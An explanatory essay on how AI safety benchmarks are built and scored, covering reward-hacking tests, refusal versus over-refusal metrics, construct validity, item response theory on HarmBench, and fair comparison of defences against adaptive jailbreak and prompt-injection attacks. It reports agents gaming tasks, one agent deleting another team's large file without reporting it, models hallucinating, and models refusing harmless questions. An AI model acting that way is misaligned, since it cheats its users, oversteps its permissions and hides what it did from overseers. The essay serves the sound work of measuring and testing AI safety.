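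Reward hacking is harder to judge than refusal. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, says that Gray Swan counts as reward hacking any tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent shouldn't cross. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was using and finished without reporting it. A reasonable person could call that carelessness rather than cheating.

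A cheating score can depend heavily on how the test defines cheating and which tasks it includes. CheatBench, a competing test from the Center for AI Safety, also measures how often agents take illegitimate shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a CheatBench rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. Grok's rate was 78% on CheatBench, and Grok 4.7's was 50.9% on Gray Swan's test. Anthropic's model cheated much less than xAI's on both tests, but none of these percentages is a general probability that an agent will cheat at work. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce the cheating.

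### Averaging over scenarios

Gray Swan's reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The 20 models' scores ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the four models with open weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%.

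With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4%. Claude Opus 5.5 scores almost exactly that, and the gap between it and GPT-6.2 Astra is smaller, at 3.3 points. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, the range of rates reasonably compatible with the test, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between scores of 2% and 4% is therefore little reason to choose one model over another, but Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly cheated more in these scenarios than models with either score. Adding new scenarios would help more than repeating the existing ones, because repeats provide no information about tasks that Gray Swan didn't include.

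### Refusal against over-refusal

Fortress includes harmless requests so that a program can't score well by refusing everything. Needless refusals may even do some harm because, as Scale AI points out, the knowledge needed to make a chemical weapon can also be used for education or protection against chemicals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* entry describes a similar test, whose 450 prompts pair harmless questions that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes. The lab marks the set as saturated, meaning nearly all models now pass nearly all of it, so it no longer distinguishes between them.

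The tester then has two numbers, and either publishes both, as Scale AI does for Fortress, or combines them. Artificial Analysis combines them in a mean that gives refusal more weight, because of the severity of the harms it covers. The simplest mean of this kind is

*S* = *wR* + (1 − *w*)*C*,

where *R* is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses, *C* is the percentage of harmless requests that it answers, and *w* is a weight greater than one half.

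Suppose a model called Cautious refuses 98% of harmful requests but answers only 70% of harmless ones, while another called Relaxed refuses 90% and answers 95%. If *w*, the weight on refusing harmful requests, is two thirds, Relaxed scores 91.7 and Cautious 88.7. If *w* is 0.8, Cautious scores 92.4 and Relaxed 91. The order changes at a weight of about 0.76, and the test results can't determine which weight is correct. That depends on how many unanswered harmless questions a person would accept to prevent one dangerous answer, and a school and a chemistry department would have good reasons to disagree.

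The type of mean also affects the score. With *w* at two thirds, the formula above gives 66.7 to a program that refuses everything. A model that refuses 55% of harmful requests and answers 85% of harmless ones gets 65, although it is of some use. A harmonic mean, which drops sharply when either number is low, would give the program that refuses everything a zero.

A tester who combines several tests must also put them on a common scale. Ubicloud, for instance, inverts attack success rates so that a higher number always means safer, then averages five categories with equal weight. Equal weighting treats a ten-point improvement in protecting confidential data as equal to one in refusing harmful requests.

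### Grading against a reference system

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades a system by comparing its rate of unacceptable answers with that of a reference system, rather than relying on the raw rate alone. Suppose the reference system fails on 4% of the prompts and a new chatbot fails on 2%, or half as often. If MLCommons switched to harder prompts that doubled both rates, the chatbot would look worse by its raw failure rate, but it would still fail half as often as the reference system.

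Scoring a chatbot relative to a reference system makes results from different sets of prompts easier to compare, provided that harder prompts affect both systems in roughly the same proportion. It also makes the grade depend on the choice of reference. If the reference were a safer system that failed on 1% of the prompts, the same chatbot, at 2%, would fail twice as often as the reference. A favourable comparison also doesn't show that a 2% failure rate is acceptable. It might be acceptable if the failures are bad poems, but almost certainly not if they are instructions on making a nerve agent.

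A reference system can't make up for attacks that the test leaves out. Cisco's researchers noted that AILuminate relies on single messages, as do HarmBench and TrustLLM, two other widely used safety tests. The reference and the chatbot could both do well on single messages but differ greatly in how safely they respond in a long conversation.

### One model on several hazards

On some hazards, Gray Swan's results put models in the same order. The tracker gives these failure rates for three models released in November:

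| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Models rank differently on prompt injection than on reward hacking. Claude Opus 5 shows this better than the pairing of Gemini 4 Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash in press reports, because it has results on both hazards. In Gray Swan's prompt-injection test that summer, which used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, attackers succeeded against it 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The Space Lab reports that this was the best result of the models compared, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0%. On reward hacking, Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1%, behind Gemini 4 Neon and at least seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

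The Gemini 4 family shows a similar split. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest injection rate in the December results, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the next lowest, at 2.5%. Yet Faisal puts the family's reward-hacking rates between 8.0% and 19.5%. At the other end of the injection ranking, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

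This is to be expected, because the two tests involve different skills. An agent resists injection by ignoring instructions that don't come from its user. It avoids reward hacking by following its user's intentions even when a shortcut would earn a better score. Injection results matter most when choosing an agent to read incoming email, and reward hacking results matter more when choosing one to write software without supervision, so an average of the two would not help much with either choice.

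### Who builds and pays for the tests

Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, according to Faisal, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It says it controls its findings, according to iAfrica, whose article draws on TechCrunch's reporting. Still, a company that hopes to sell tests to a developer has some reason not to embarrass that developer. Bak-Coleman (2026) makes this criticism of the AI Evaluator Forum's independence rules in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He argues that the rules can't stop an evaluator from worrying about whether a developer will invite it back, and that they don't cover recent employment or pending job offers. He wasn't writing about Gray Swan, but the worry about future business applies to any tester that depends on the industry it tests.

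Nvidia makes models that the tracker rates, and it also developed 12 benchmarks with Gray Swan. Fakti.bg counts these among the tracker's 17, although Faisal describes them as additions still to come. There is no obvious sign of favouritism. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst injection result reported, and it was the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November competition. These results don't rule out the possibility that Nvidia influenced which hazards Gray Swan tests.

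Artificial Analysis also worked with Nvidia, along with Microsoft, to develop the list of risks that accompanies the Safety Index. Other companies, including Gray Swan, Scale AI and Cisco, supported the work. The list's five broad areas (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human–AI interaction and bias) match the five general risk areas in Gray Swan's tracker almost word for word. So when both measures treat a hazard as important, this may reflect shared partners rather than two independent judgements.

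## Do safety benchmarks measure what they name?

A safety benchmark can measure something other than what its name suggests, even when the tester chooses hazards sensibly and judges every answer correctly. BBQ, a widely reported benchmark of social bias, includes a question about Maria and John, who often go to the gym together. The model has to say which of them is strong, and the right answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may be bad at noticing when a question can't be answered.

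Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is meant to measure rather than something else. Nobody can observe a construct such as harmlessness directly, so researchers look for patterns that should appear in the results if a benchmark really measures it. Benchmarks with the same label should rank models similarly (convergence), and should agree more closely with each other than with benchmarks that have different labels (discrimination). If a benchmark measures a single attribute, one number per model should also be enough to predict which items that model passes, after accounting for item difficulty.

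These checks concern only whether a benchmark measures the property it is named for. A benchmark could pass all of them and still be a poor predictor of how a system behaves with real users.

### How often benchmark authors check

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked at how researchers justify their benchmarks. (The review by Rismani and colleagues has almost the same title but is unrelated.) The study began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and 29 expert reviewers read the 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one.

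Of the papers, 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared the benchmark with others that measure something similar. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and another refuses 87. If the two results are independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 percentage points, so the 3-point gap could easily be due to chance.

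Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Definitions in AI alignment benchmarks were especially likely to be contested, because these benchmarks often target qualities people disagree about, such as harmlessness. Two teams with different ideas of harmlessness could each build a careful benchmark and still rank the same models differently.

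Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark authors should define the phenomenon precisely and measure its parts separately, remove unrelated demands such as a difficult answer format, choose items that represent the whole range of relevant tasks, and report uncertainty. They should also check whether models saw the items in training, analyse the errors that models make, explain the limits of any reused data, and argue explicitly that the task is relevant to the phenomenon.

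The review mainly covers benchmarks of ability, and only 8.1% of its benchmarks concern alignment. It also leaves out tests that companies such as Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis release without a conference paper. On the 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement between reviewers was moderate (a mean kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A paper that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a valid benchmark, but someone has to run the models and compare the results to find out.

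### Same label, different order

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for ability and 39 for safety. They labelled each benchmark with one of 11 concepts, such as reasoning, refusal, bias or privacy, based on its creators' description.

The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. Four were saturated, and four ranked models by how well they followed an answer format. One of the latter four had instructions to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two-word answers, such as the directions from an office to a garden. Of the 53 models, 47 scored zero on all 52 questions.

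The researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between the model rankings for each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. Rankings agreed well between benchmarks of the same ability but much less between benchmarks of the same safety concept, where the average correlation was 0.29 lower. Correlations among benchmarks labelled refusal, bias or safety detection (recognising unsafe text) were often close to zero or negative.

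Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. A concept such as bias may have several parts that don't correlate. One benchmark might test whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a passage is ambiguous, and another whether it makes different decisions about men and women. A model could do well on the first and badly on the second without either result being wrong. The researchers also chose the labels themselves and kept them fairly broad, because benchmark creators often describe their aims vaguely.

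Another possible explanation is that the models didn't differ enough. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that tests correlate only when their items vary enough in difficulty to spread out the test-takers. If every model refuses between 95% and 97% of requests, their ranking is largely noise and won't match their ranking on another test. Desai and colleagues removed the benchmarks with the most tightly clustered scores, but some of the rest may have had the same problem to a lesser degree.

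Some refusal benchmarks agree closely. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench across 134 models. But their factor analysis, which groups scores that rise and fall together, split the five benchmarks they list as tests of refusing harm across three groups.

| Benchmarks | Researchers' name for the group | How answers are scored |
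|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard (in reverse) | Refusal strictness | Language model |
| Do-Not-Answer, TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Classifier or text-similarity model |
| AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Matching set phrases |

The refusal benchmarks here are HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. The truthfulness group was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation 0.01), although Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should refuse. The three groups exactly match the three ways of scoring answers, so some of the difference between them may come from the scoring rather than the models' behaviour.

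### The effect of scoring format

Desai and colleagues tested whether format affects agreement between benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Their regression predicted how closely each pair agreed based on whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. A larger coefficient means that sharing the feature is associated with closer agreement.

| How the researchers grouped formats | Coefficient for shared format | Coefficient for shared concept |
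|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, exact match, or judge model | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| Judge model or anything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

Shared format was the better predictor under both groupings, and under the second a shared concept didn't predict closer agreement at all.

This result is less clear-cut than it looks because format and concept overlap heavily in these three sets of benchmarks. Every benchmark scored by a judge model tests refusal, and every refusal benchmark except a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench is scored by a judge model. Separating benchmarks by whether they use a judge therefore gives almost the same groups as separating refusal from ability. That multiple-choice version behaved more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests, which supports the researchers' reading, but it is a single case.

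The bias benchmarks provide better evidence. If they measured gender bias and racial bias, two tests of gender bias should agree more closely than a test of gender bias and a test of racial bias. Instead, scores for different groups on the same benchmark, such as BBQ's scores for gender and race, agreed much more closely than scores for the same group on different benchmarks, with a difference of 0.72 in average correlation. Versions of one benchmark share their question style as well as their scoring, so this doesn't isolate the effect of format, but it does show that the design of a bias test can affect its scores more than which group the bias is against.

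Agreement between two benchmarks that both use judge models is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between benchmarks with different formats. The quirks of one judge don't seem to explain the agreement, since Desai and colleagues rescored four benchmarks with a second judge model and their main results barely changed.

### Different labels, similar order

The ability benchmarks distinguished poorly between different abilities. Reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with each other. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more strongly with ability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts. The average difference was only 0.04, but any correlation with ability makes it harder to treat rising scores as evidence of progress in safety.

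A safety score can also mix a model's knowledge with its tendency to refuse, because of how testers count refusals. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions that Desai and colleagues gave it, and they scored each refusal as a wrong answer. A low score could therefore mean that a model lacks the knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but refuses to answer.

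BBQ is their clearest example of a benchmark with a questionable label. Its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). The gym question suggests why. Two models could each get 80 of 100 such questions right, but the first might pick the stereotyped answer every time it is wrong, while the second splits its errors evenly between the stereotyped answer and the opposite one. Their accuracy would be the same, but only the first would show a consistent bias.

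BBQ has a separate bias score, but companies more often report accuracy. In the model releases that Desai and colleagues checked, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. A reader who sees BBQ accuracy rise from one model to the next can't tell whether the new model is less biased or just better at reasoning.

A low BBQ score is still a reasonable warning, because a model that answers "John" through bad reasoning has still given the user a stereotyped answer. The score may also correlate with reasoning because developers with the most able models do more to reduce bias, in which case the two would rise together even if BBQ measured bias perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't remove the influence of general ability, which may affect many of the benchmarks at once.

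Over-refusal benchmarks partly succeed in distinguishing over-refusal from other properties. OR-Bench correlated more strongly with other over-refusal benchmarks than with benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. But models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Refusal and over-refusal scores had an average correlation of −0.42, with higher scores meaning better behaviour on both.

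It is less clear whether refusal and over-refusal are two attributes or opposite ends of one. Desai and colleagues found that separate traits predicted models' answers on refusal and over-refusal benchmarks much better than a shared trait did. However, their formula for a shared trait can't represent two scores that move in opposite directions. They describe reversing the scores of some other benchmarks to get around this, but don't mention doing so for these. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat refusal and over-refusal as opposite ends of refusal strictness.

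Eight of Desai and colleagues' nine main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, and the gap in agreement between ability and safety benchmarks was wider among the later models. The ninth finding, about OR-Bench, had the same direction in both groups but was no longer statistically clear with fewer models. However, the study covers only automatically scored, single-message tests, so it can't show whether tests of agents, such as those for reward hacking, agree any better.

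### Saturation in HELM Safety

HELM Safety averages each model's results on five benchmarks into one score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the four that could plausibly measure how readily a model refuses harmful requests, using results for 81 models from the version of HELM Safety available in June 2026.

Three of the four benchmarks were saturated, with average pass rates between 92% and 94% on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful half of XSTest. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, still distinguished between the models.

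An overall score can hide a real difference between models when some of its benchmarks are saturated. If two models are level on four saturated benchmarks and 20 points apart on a fifth, an equally weighted average puts them only 4 points apart. A reader who sees only the average wouldn't know to look at the fifth benchmark, which is the only one that can distinguish the models.

A saturated benchmark can still be valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) explains that saturation depends on which models are being compared and when. XSTest may still be good for catching a weak model that answers dangerous questions. Saturation is also common outside safety. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

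### Testing HarmBench for a single attribute

HarmBench was the only one of the four benchmarks with enough variation for Stewart and colleagues to study item by item. Its 398 items include 199 direct requests for harmful help, 99 requests set in a longer scenario, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The overall score combines all three types, so a model scores 74.9% whether it fails only the 100 copyright items or passes all of those and gives harmful help on 100 of the others.

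To find out whether one attribute could explain the results, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is at the same time. The usual formula is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. (This is a property of a single item, unlike discrimination between benchmarks.) When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of passing. When ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% if *a* is 1 and 95% if *a* is 3.

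*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the same formula to give each model a single "latent safety ability" on each benchmark. Here "ability" means the tendency to refuse harmful requests, and a difficult item is one that even fairly safe models tend to fail. *Position* (2025) notes that two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they fail items that differ in discrimination.

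The formula assumes that each model has one ability that lies behind all its answers. Stewart and colleagues compared it with versions that give each model several abilities, such as one for each type of request. They fitted each version to 80% of the results, used it to predict the other 20%, and repeated this with five different splits. They measured error with log-loss, which is lower when a formula gives a higher probability to what happened. Assigning 50% to everything gives a loss of 0.693. The last column below converts each loss into the probability that the formula typically gave to the actual result (the geometric mean, e^(−loss)).

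| Version | Loss on held-out results | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, formula above | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, plus a minimum chance of passing each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten abilities, with no preset groups of items | 0.282–0.287 | 75% |
| Three abilities, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, by subject | 0.255 | 77% |

The first row's loss of 0.470 makes the case for a single attribute look weaker than it is. It probably reflects trouble fitting the formula to only 81 models, since a simpler one-ability version, in which all items have equal discrimination, had a loss of 0.330. A fairer comparison is the best one-ability result, 0.322, against 0.258 with three abilities. The three-ability version did better in all five splits. The seven-ability version was very slightly better still but needed many more estimated quantities, so the researchers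 preferred three. They claim that one ability is too few, but not that three is the true number.

Copyright items account for much of the separation. Models' estimated abilities on direct requests and on scenarios correlated at 0.785, while their ability on copyright items correlated with the other two at 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training, rather than on whether it recognises a request as harmful and declines.

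When the researchers removed the copyright items, separate abilities for direct requests and scenarios still predicted better than a single ability, but by much less. The loss was 0.278 against 0.293, which corresponds to a typical probability of 76% against 75%. The researchers say this alone doesn't establish two distinct attributes. Someone who wants a rough measure of refusal could reasonably use HarmBench without the copyright items, but the full score is harder to defend as a measure of one thing.

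### When two developers' models differ on an item

Stewart and colleagues also tested whether a model's developer affects which items it passes. If HarmBench measured only the tendency to refuse, two models with the same overall tendency should be equally likely to pass any given item, whichever company made them. The test, called differential item functioning, began as a way to find exam questions that are unexpectedly hard for one group of students.

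They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, the only two developers with at least eight models in the data. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability and compared the two companies' pass rates on each item within each band. To allow for chance, they simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference, and flagged an item only if its gap was larger than the biggest gap in 95% of the simulations.

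Matching models on overall ability flagged 13 of the 398 items, while matching them on ability for the relevant type of request flagged only one. This is probably because models with the same total have different strengths. Suppose one company's models refuse more copyright requests and the other's refuse more direct requests for harmful help. Models with equal totals would then differ on individual items of both kinds, and most of those differences would disappear if each kind had its own score.

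But the smaller number of flags doesn't prove that the developers are alike. The researchers estimated ability from the same items they were testing, so matching models on a narrower ability can hide a real difference between companies. Two items on cybercrime still stood out when the researchers matched models by subject. The test also can't show which company's models are safer overall, because it is designed to compare models of equal ability. For example, it flagged no items when comparing closed and open models, even though their average pass rates were 77.6% and 50.7%.

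The result also calls for caution because the 81 models are whichever ones HELM had tested, and models from one company share training methods, so they aren't independent. Two judge models scored the answers, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it full marks. A more lenient rule, or HarmBench's original scoring program, might have produced a different pattern. Their conclusion about HELM's version of HarmBench doesn't automatically extend to other uses, such as comparing attacks and defences.

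### Scores that combine several attributes

A score doesn't have to measure one attribute to be useful. The Apgar score, which Desai and colleagues mention as an exception to their own approach, adds up five signs in a newborn, including heart rate, breathing and muscle tone. The signs needn't correlate with one another or measure a single underlying quality. The total is useful because each sign bears on the same decision, whether the baby needs help.

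A safety score could work in the same way. Stewart and colleagues accept that a combined score can rank models for overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes. A company that wants to exclude the worst few models from a long list may not care whether their failures involve copyright or chemical weapons. But the difference matters to someone choosing a chatbot for a chemistry department, and the combined score could mislead them.

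The comparison with the Apgar score supports combining different measures, but each one must still measure what it names, as heart rate does in the Apgar score. If BBQ accuracy mainly reflects reasoning, including it in a combined score adds a measure of reasoning labelled as bias. A saturated benchmark adds almost nothing to a comparison of strong models. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting ability, safety behaviour and governance separately, so that strength in one can't hide weakness in another.

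Outsiders can check what a combined score contains only if they can see which models passed which items. Stewart and colleagues could study HarmBench because HELM publishes those results, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing them should be required. Test makers could do this and still keep their items secret. Gray Swan, for example, could number its items and publish each model's result on each one without the wording. Outsiders could then test whether one attribute explains the results, but not identify that attribute.

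## What makes a comparison of two techniques fair?

Even a valid benchmark can favour the worse technique if researchers test the techniques under different conditions. Suppose a researcher trains a chatbot with a new safety method and finds that it gives half as many harmful answers as a chatbot trained with an older method. The new method may be better, but its chatbot may also have started from a better model, had more training data or more careful adjustment, or faced a test that catches only the older method's weaknesses. In a fair comparison, researchers keep these conditions equal or report how they differ, and they also report how much each method reduces the chatbot's usefulness.

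### The starting model and the data

Some of the best evidence on unequal conditions comes from outside AI safety. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) re-examined research on metric learning, which trains a program to judge how alike two things are, such as whether two photographs show the same species of bird. Papers in the field often claimed to more than double the accuracy of ten-year-old methods.

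One widely cited paper from 2017 claimed huge gains for its new method, but it applied that method to a network called ResNet50 and the competing methods to an older network, GoogleNet. Musgrave and colleagues measured how often each network found a correct match before any metric learning. On three standard sets of images, ResNet50 scored 48.7%, 43.5% and 52.9%, and GoogleNet scored 41.1%, 33.9% and 45.2%. The new method started 7.6 to 9.6 percentage points ahead, so much of its apparent gain probably came from the network.

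The training data also differed in ways that readers couldn't see. Most papers described a simple way of cropping the training images, but the code for some recent ones used a more elaborate method that gives the program more variety to learn from. The code for a 2019 paper also included a setting that the paper didn't mention and that, according to comments in the code, added 2 points on one set of images.

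Safety researchers can give two techniques the same starting point by applying each to a copy of the same model. They need to repeat the test on other models to show that the same technique works better on those too.

### Tuning effort and computing power

Researchers must adjust the settings of a training method, and they tend to work harder on their own method than on the one they hope to beat. In metric learning, many papers reported improvements of over 100% on the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low scores for older methods to poor implementations in a 2016 paper. The implementations used only a small part of the information in each batch of images, and one had a setting of 1 when the best value is around 0.1. Later researchers mostly copied the low scores instead of running the older methods themselves.

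Musgrave and colleagues then gave every method the same network, data and tuning procedure, with 50 rounds of automated search for good settings, and averaged the results of ten training runs. Accuracy was roughly flat for methods published between 2006 and 2019. On the bird photographs, the 2006 method's top match was correct 68.1% of the time, compared with 67.7% for the best newer method. Newer methods did better on cars (85.5% against 81.8%) and on shop products (76.2% against 73.1%), so the field had made some progress, but accuracy had come nowhere near doubling.

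Most of the papers had also chosen their settings by looking at results on the test itself. This can make one technique look better by luck alone. Suppose two safety techniques each have a true failure rate of 4%, and a researcher tests the older one once on 400 items but tries the new one with 20 different settings, none better than another. If the 20 results vary independently, the lowest will on average be a little over 2%. If the researcher reports only that result, the new technique will seem to cut the failure rate by about half. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because the settings are all tested on the same items and their results would be partly correlated.

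Identical settings can also be unfair, because they can make a competitive method look weak. A method called FastAP did poorly in Musgrave and colleagues' main experiments, where the program processed 32 images at a time, but it performed as well as the others on the bird photographs when the program processed 256 at a time. It is usually fairer to give each technique the same budget of trial runs and computing time, let it use the settings that suit it, and publish the budget.

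Some safety techniques also use computing power every time the system answers, for example because the model reasons before replying or a second model checks the reply. If such a technique beats a filter that needs little computation, part of the advantage may come from the extra computation. The comparison should report how much computation each answer takes, and ideally show how well the filter could do with the same amount.

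### What HarmBench standardised

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* to make experiments on attacks and defences comparable. They found that ten earlier papers used at least nine different test set-ups and rarely compared the same methods, so nobody could say which attack or defence was strongest.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that draw out a given harmful behaviour:

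ASR = (1/*N*) Σ *c*(*f*_T(*x*ᵢ), *y*).

Here *y* is the behaviour, *x*ᵢ is one of *N* prompts, and *f*_T(*x*ᵢ) is the model's answer, cut off after T tokens (words or pieces of words). The classifier *c* gives 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Mazeika and colleagues found that the choice of T could change the success rate by up to 30% when the scoring program looked for set phrases. A model might start to comply and then refuse, and a short cut-off would miss the refusal. Earlier papers had used different cut-offs, so one defence could appear to beat another only because its inventors had let the model write more or less. HarmBench sets T at 512 for everyone.

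It also uses a fixed set of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images. Developers may use 100 of them to adjust a technique, but must not tune on the other 410 or on items that mean the same thing. This rule addresses the problem that Musgrave and colleagues found in metric learning, though it depends on researchers following it.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested the scoring programs on answers that might fool them. In some of these answers, the model refused at first and then complied. Others were harmless paragraphs chosen at random, or harmful text about something other than the request. Many previously used programs handled such answers badly.

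With these conditions fixed, the researchers ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. No defence worked well against every attack, so which of two defences ranks higher can depend on which attacks a paper includes. The researchers also used HarmBench to test their own training method, which resisted one well-known attack better than earlier defences did. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) counts this close link between testing and training as a strength, because researchers can improve attacks and defences together. But HarmBench's designers were testing their own method, which is a good reason for others to repeat the result.

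### Equal effort to break each technique

The same prompts can test one defence harder than another. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains why in the case of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a program err. Researchers developed the existing attacks, and chose their default settings, by testing them against earlier defences. A fixed set of attacks therefore tends to favour the newest defence, which may do well only because nobody has yet adapted an attack to it.

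The remedy is to test each defence with an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this as an attack built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. If the inventors then change the defence, the testers must start again with the new version. The paper also recommends that testers run many attacks and count a success on each item where any of them works. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 30 of 100 items, and 10 of those items are the same. An attacker who can try both succeeds on 50 items.

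Inventors' own adaptive tests aren't enough to show that a defence works, partly because inventors have little to gain by breaking their own work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got round all 13 of the defences they examined, which came from leading conferences and whose inventors had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and the researchers concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated.

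The habit of testing against fixed attacks carried over to language models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that many academic evaluations of defences still did not use adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

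Ranking those defences by their published figures would have been meaningless. If one paper reports an attack success rate of 1% and another 4%, but both rates exceed 90% under a serious attack, the 3-point gap is no reason to prefer either defence. The original papers may have been honest, but readers took results for particular attacks as a measure of how well the defence worked in general.

HarmBench and similar tests therefore have a narrower use. They can show with little effort that a defence is weak against known attacks, but passing them is much weaker evidence that a defence is strong. To compare two defences that both pass, researchers need to give equally skilled testers the same time and number of attempts on each, and report how the attack success rate rises with effort. A defence that fails after 1,000 attempts may be more useful than one that fails after five, especially if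 the operator can spot and ban persistent attackers, but a single final success rate would not show this difference.

Safeguards for open-weight models raise the same problem, because anyone who downloads a model can train it further. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a method meant to make safeguards survive such training, and described it as the first to be robust under the paper's tests. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined methods of this kind, including that one, and found that details of how testers carried out the further training could make the safeguards look much more durable than they were. Qi and colleagues advised researchers to limit their claims to precisely stated conditions. The first paper partly did this by referring to its tests, but a reader who remembers only "tamper-resistant"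 will miss that condition.

### The cost in usefulness

A technique can also score better on a safety metric by making the system less useful. OpenAI (2025) tested its own models and Anthropic's Claude models on questions meant to reveal hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and hallucinated more. The models had no tools such as web browsing, so the questions were harder than they would be in ordinary use.

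When one model is more cautious and answers fewer questions than another, which has the lower error rate can depend on the denominator. Suppose the cautious model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 wrong, while the other answers 90 and gets 36 wrong. As a share of all the questions, the cautious model's error rate is 15% and the other's is 36%. As a share of the questions each model answered, the rates are 50% and 40%. A paper that reported only one of these comparisons could therefore make either model look better.

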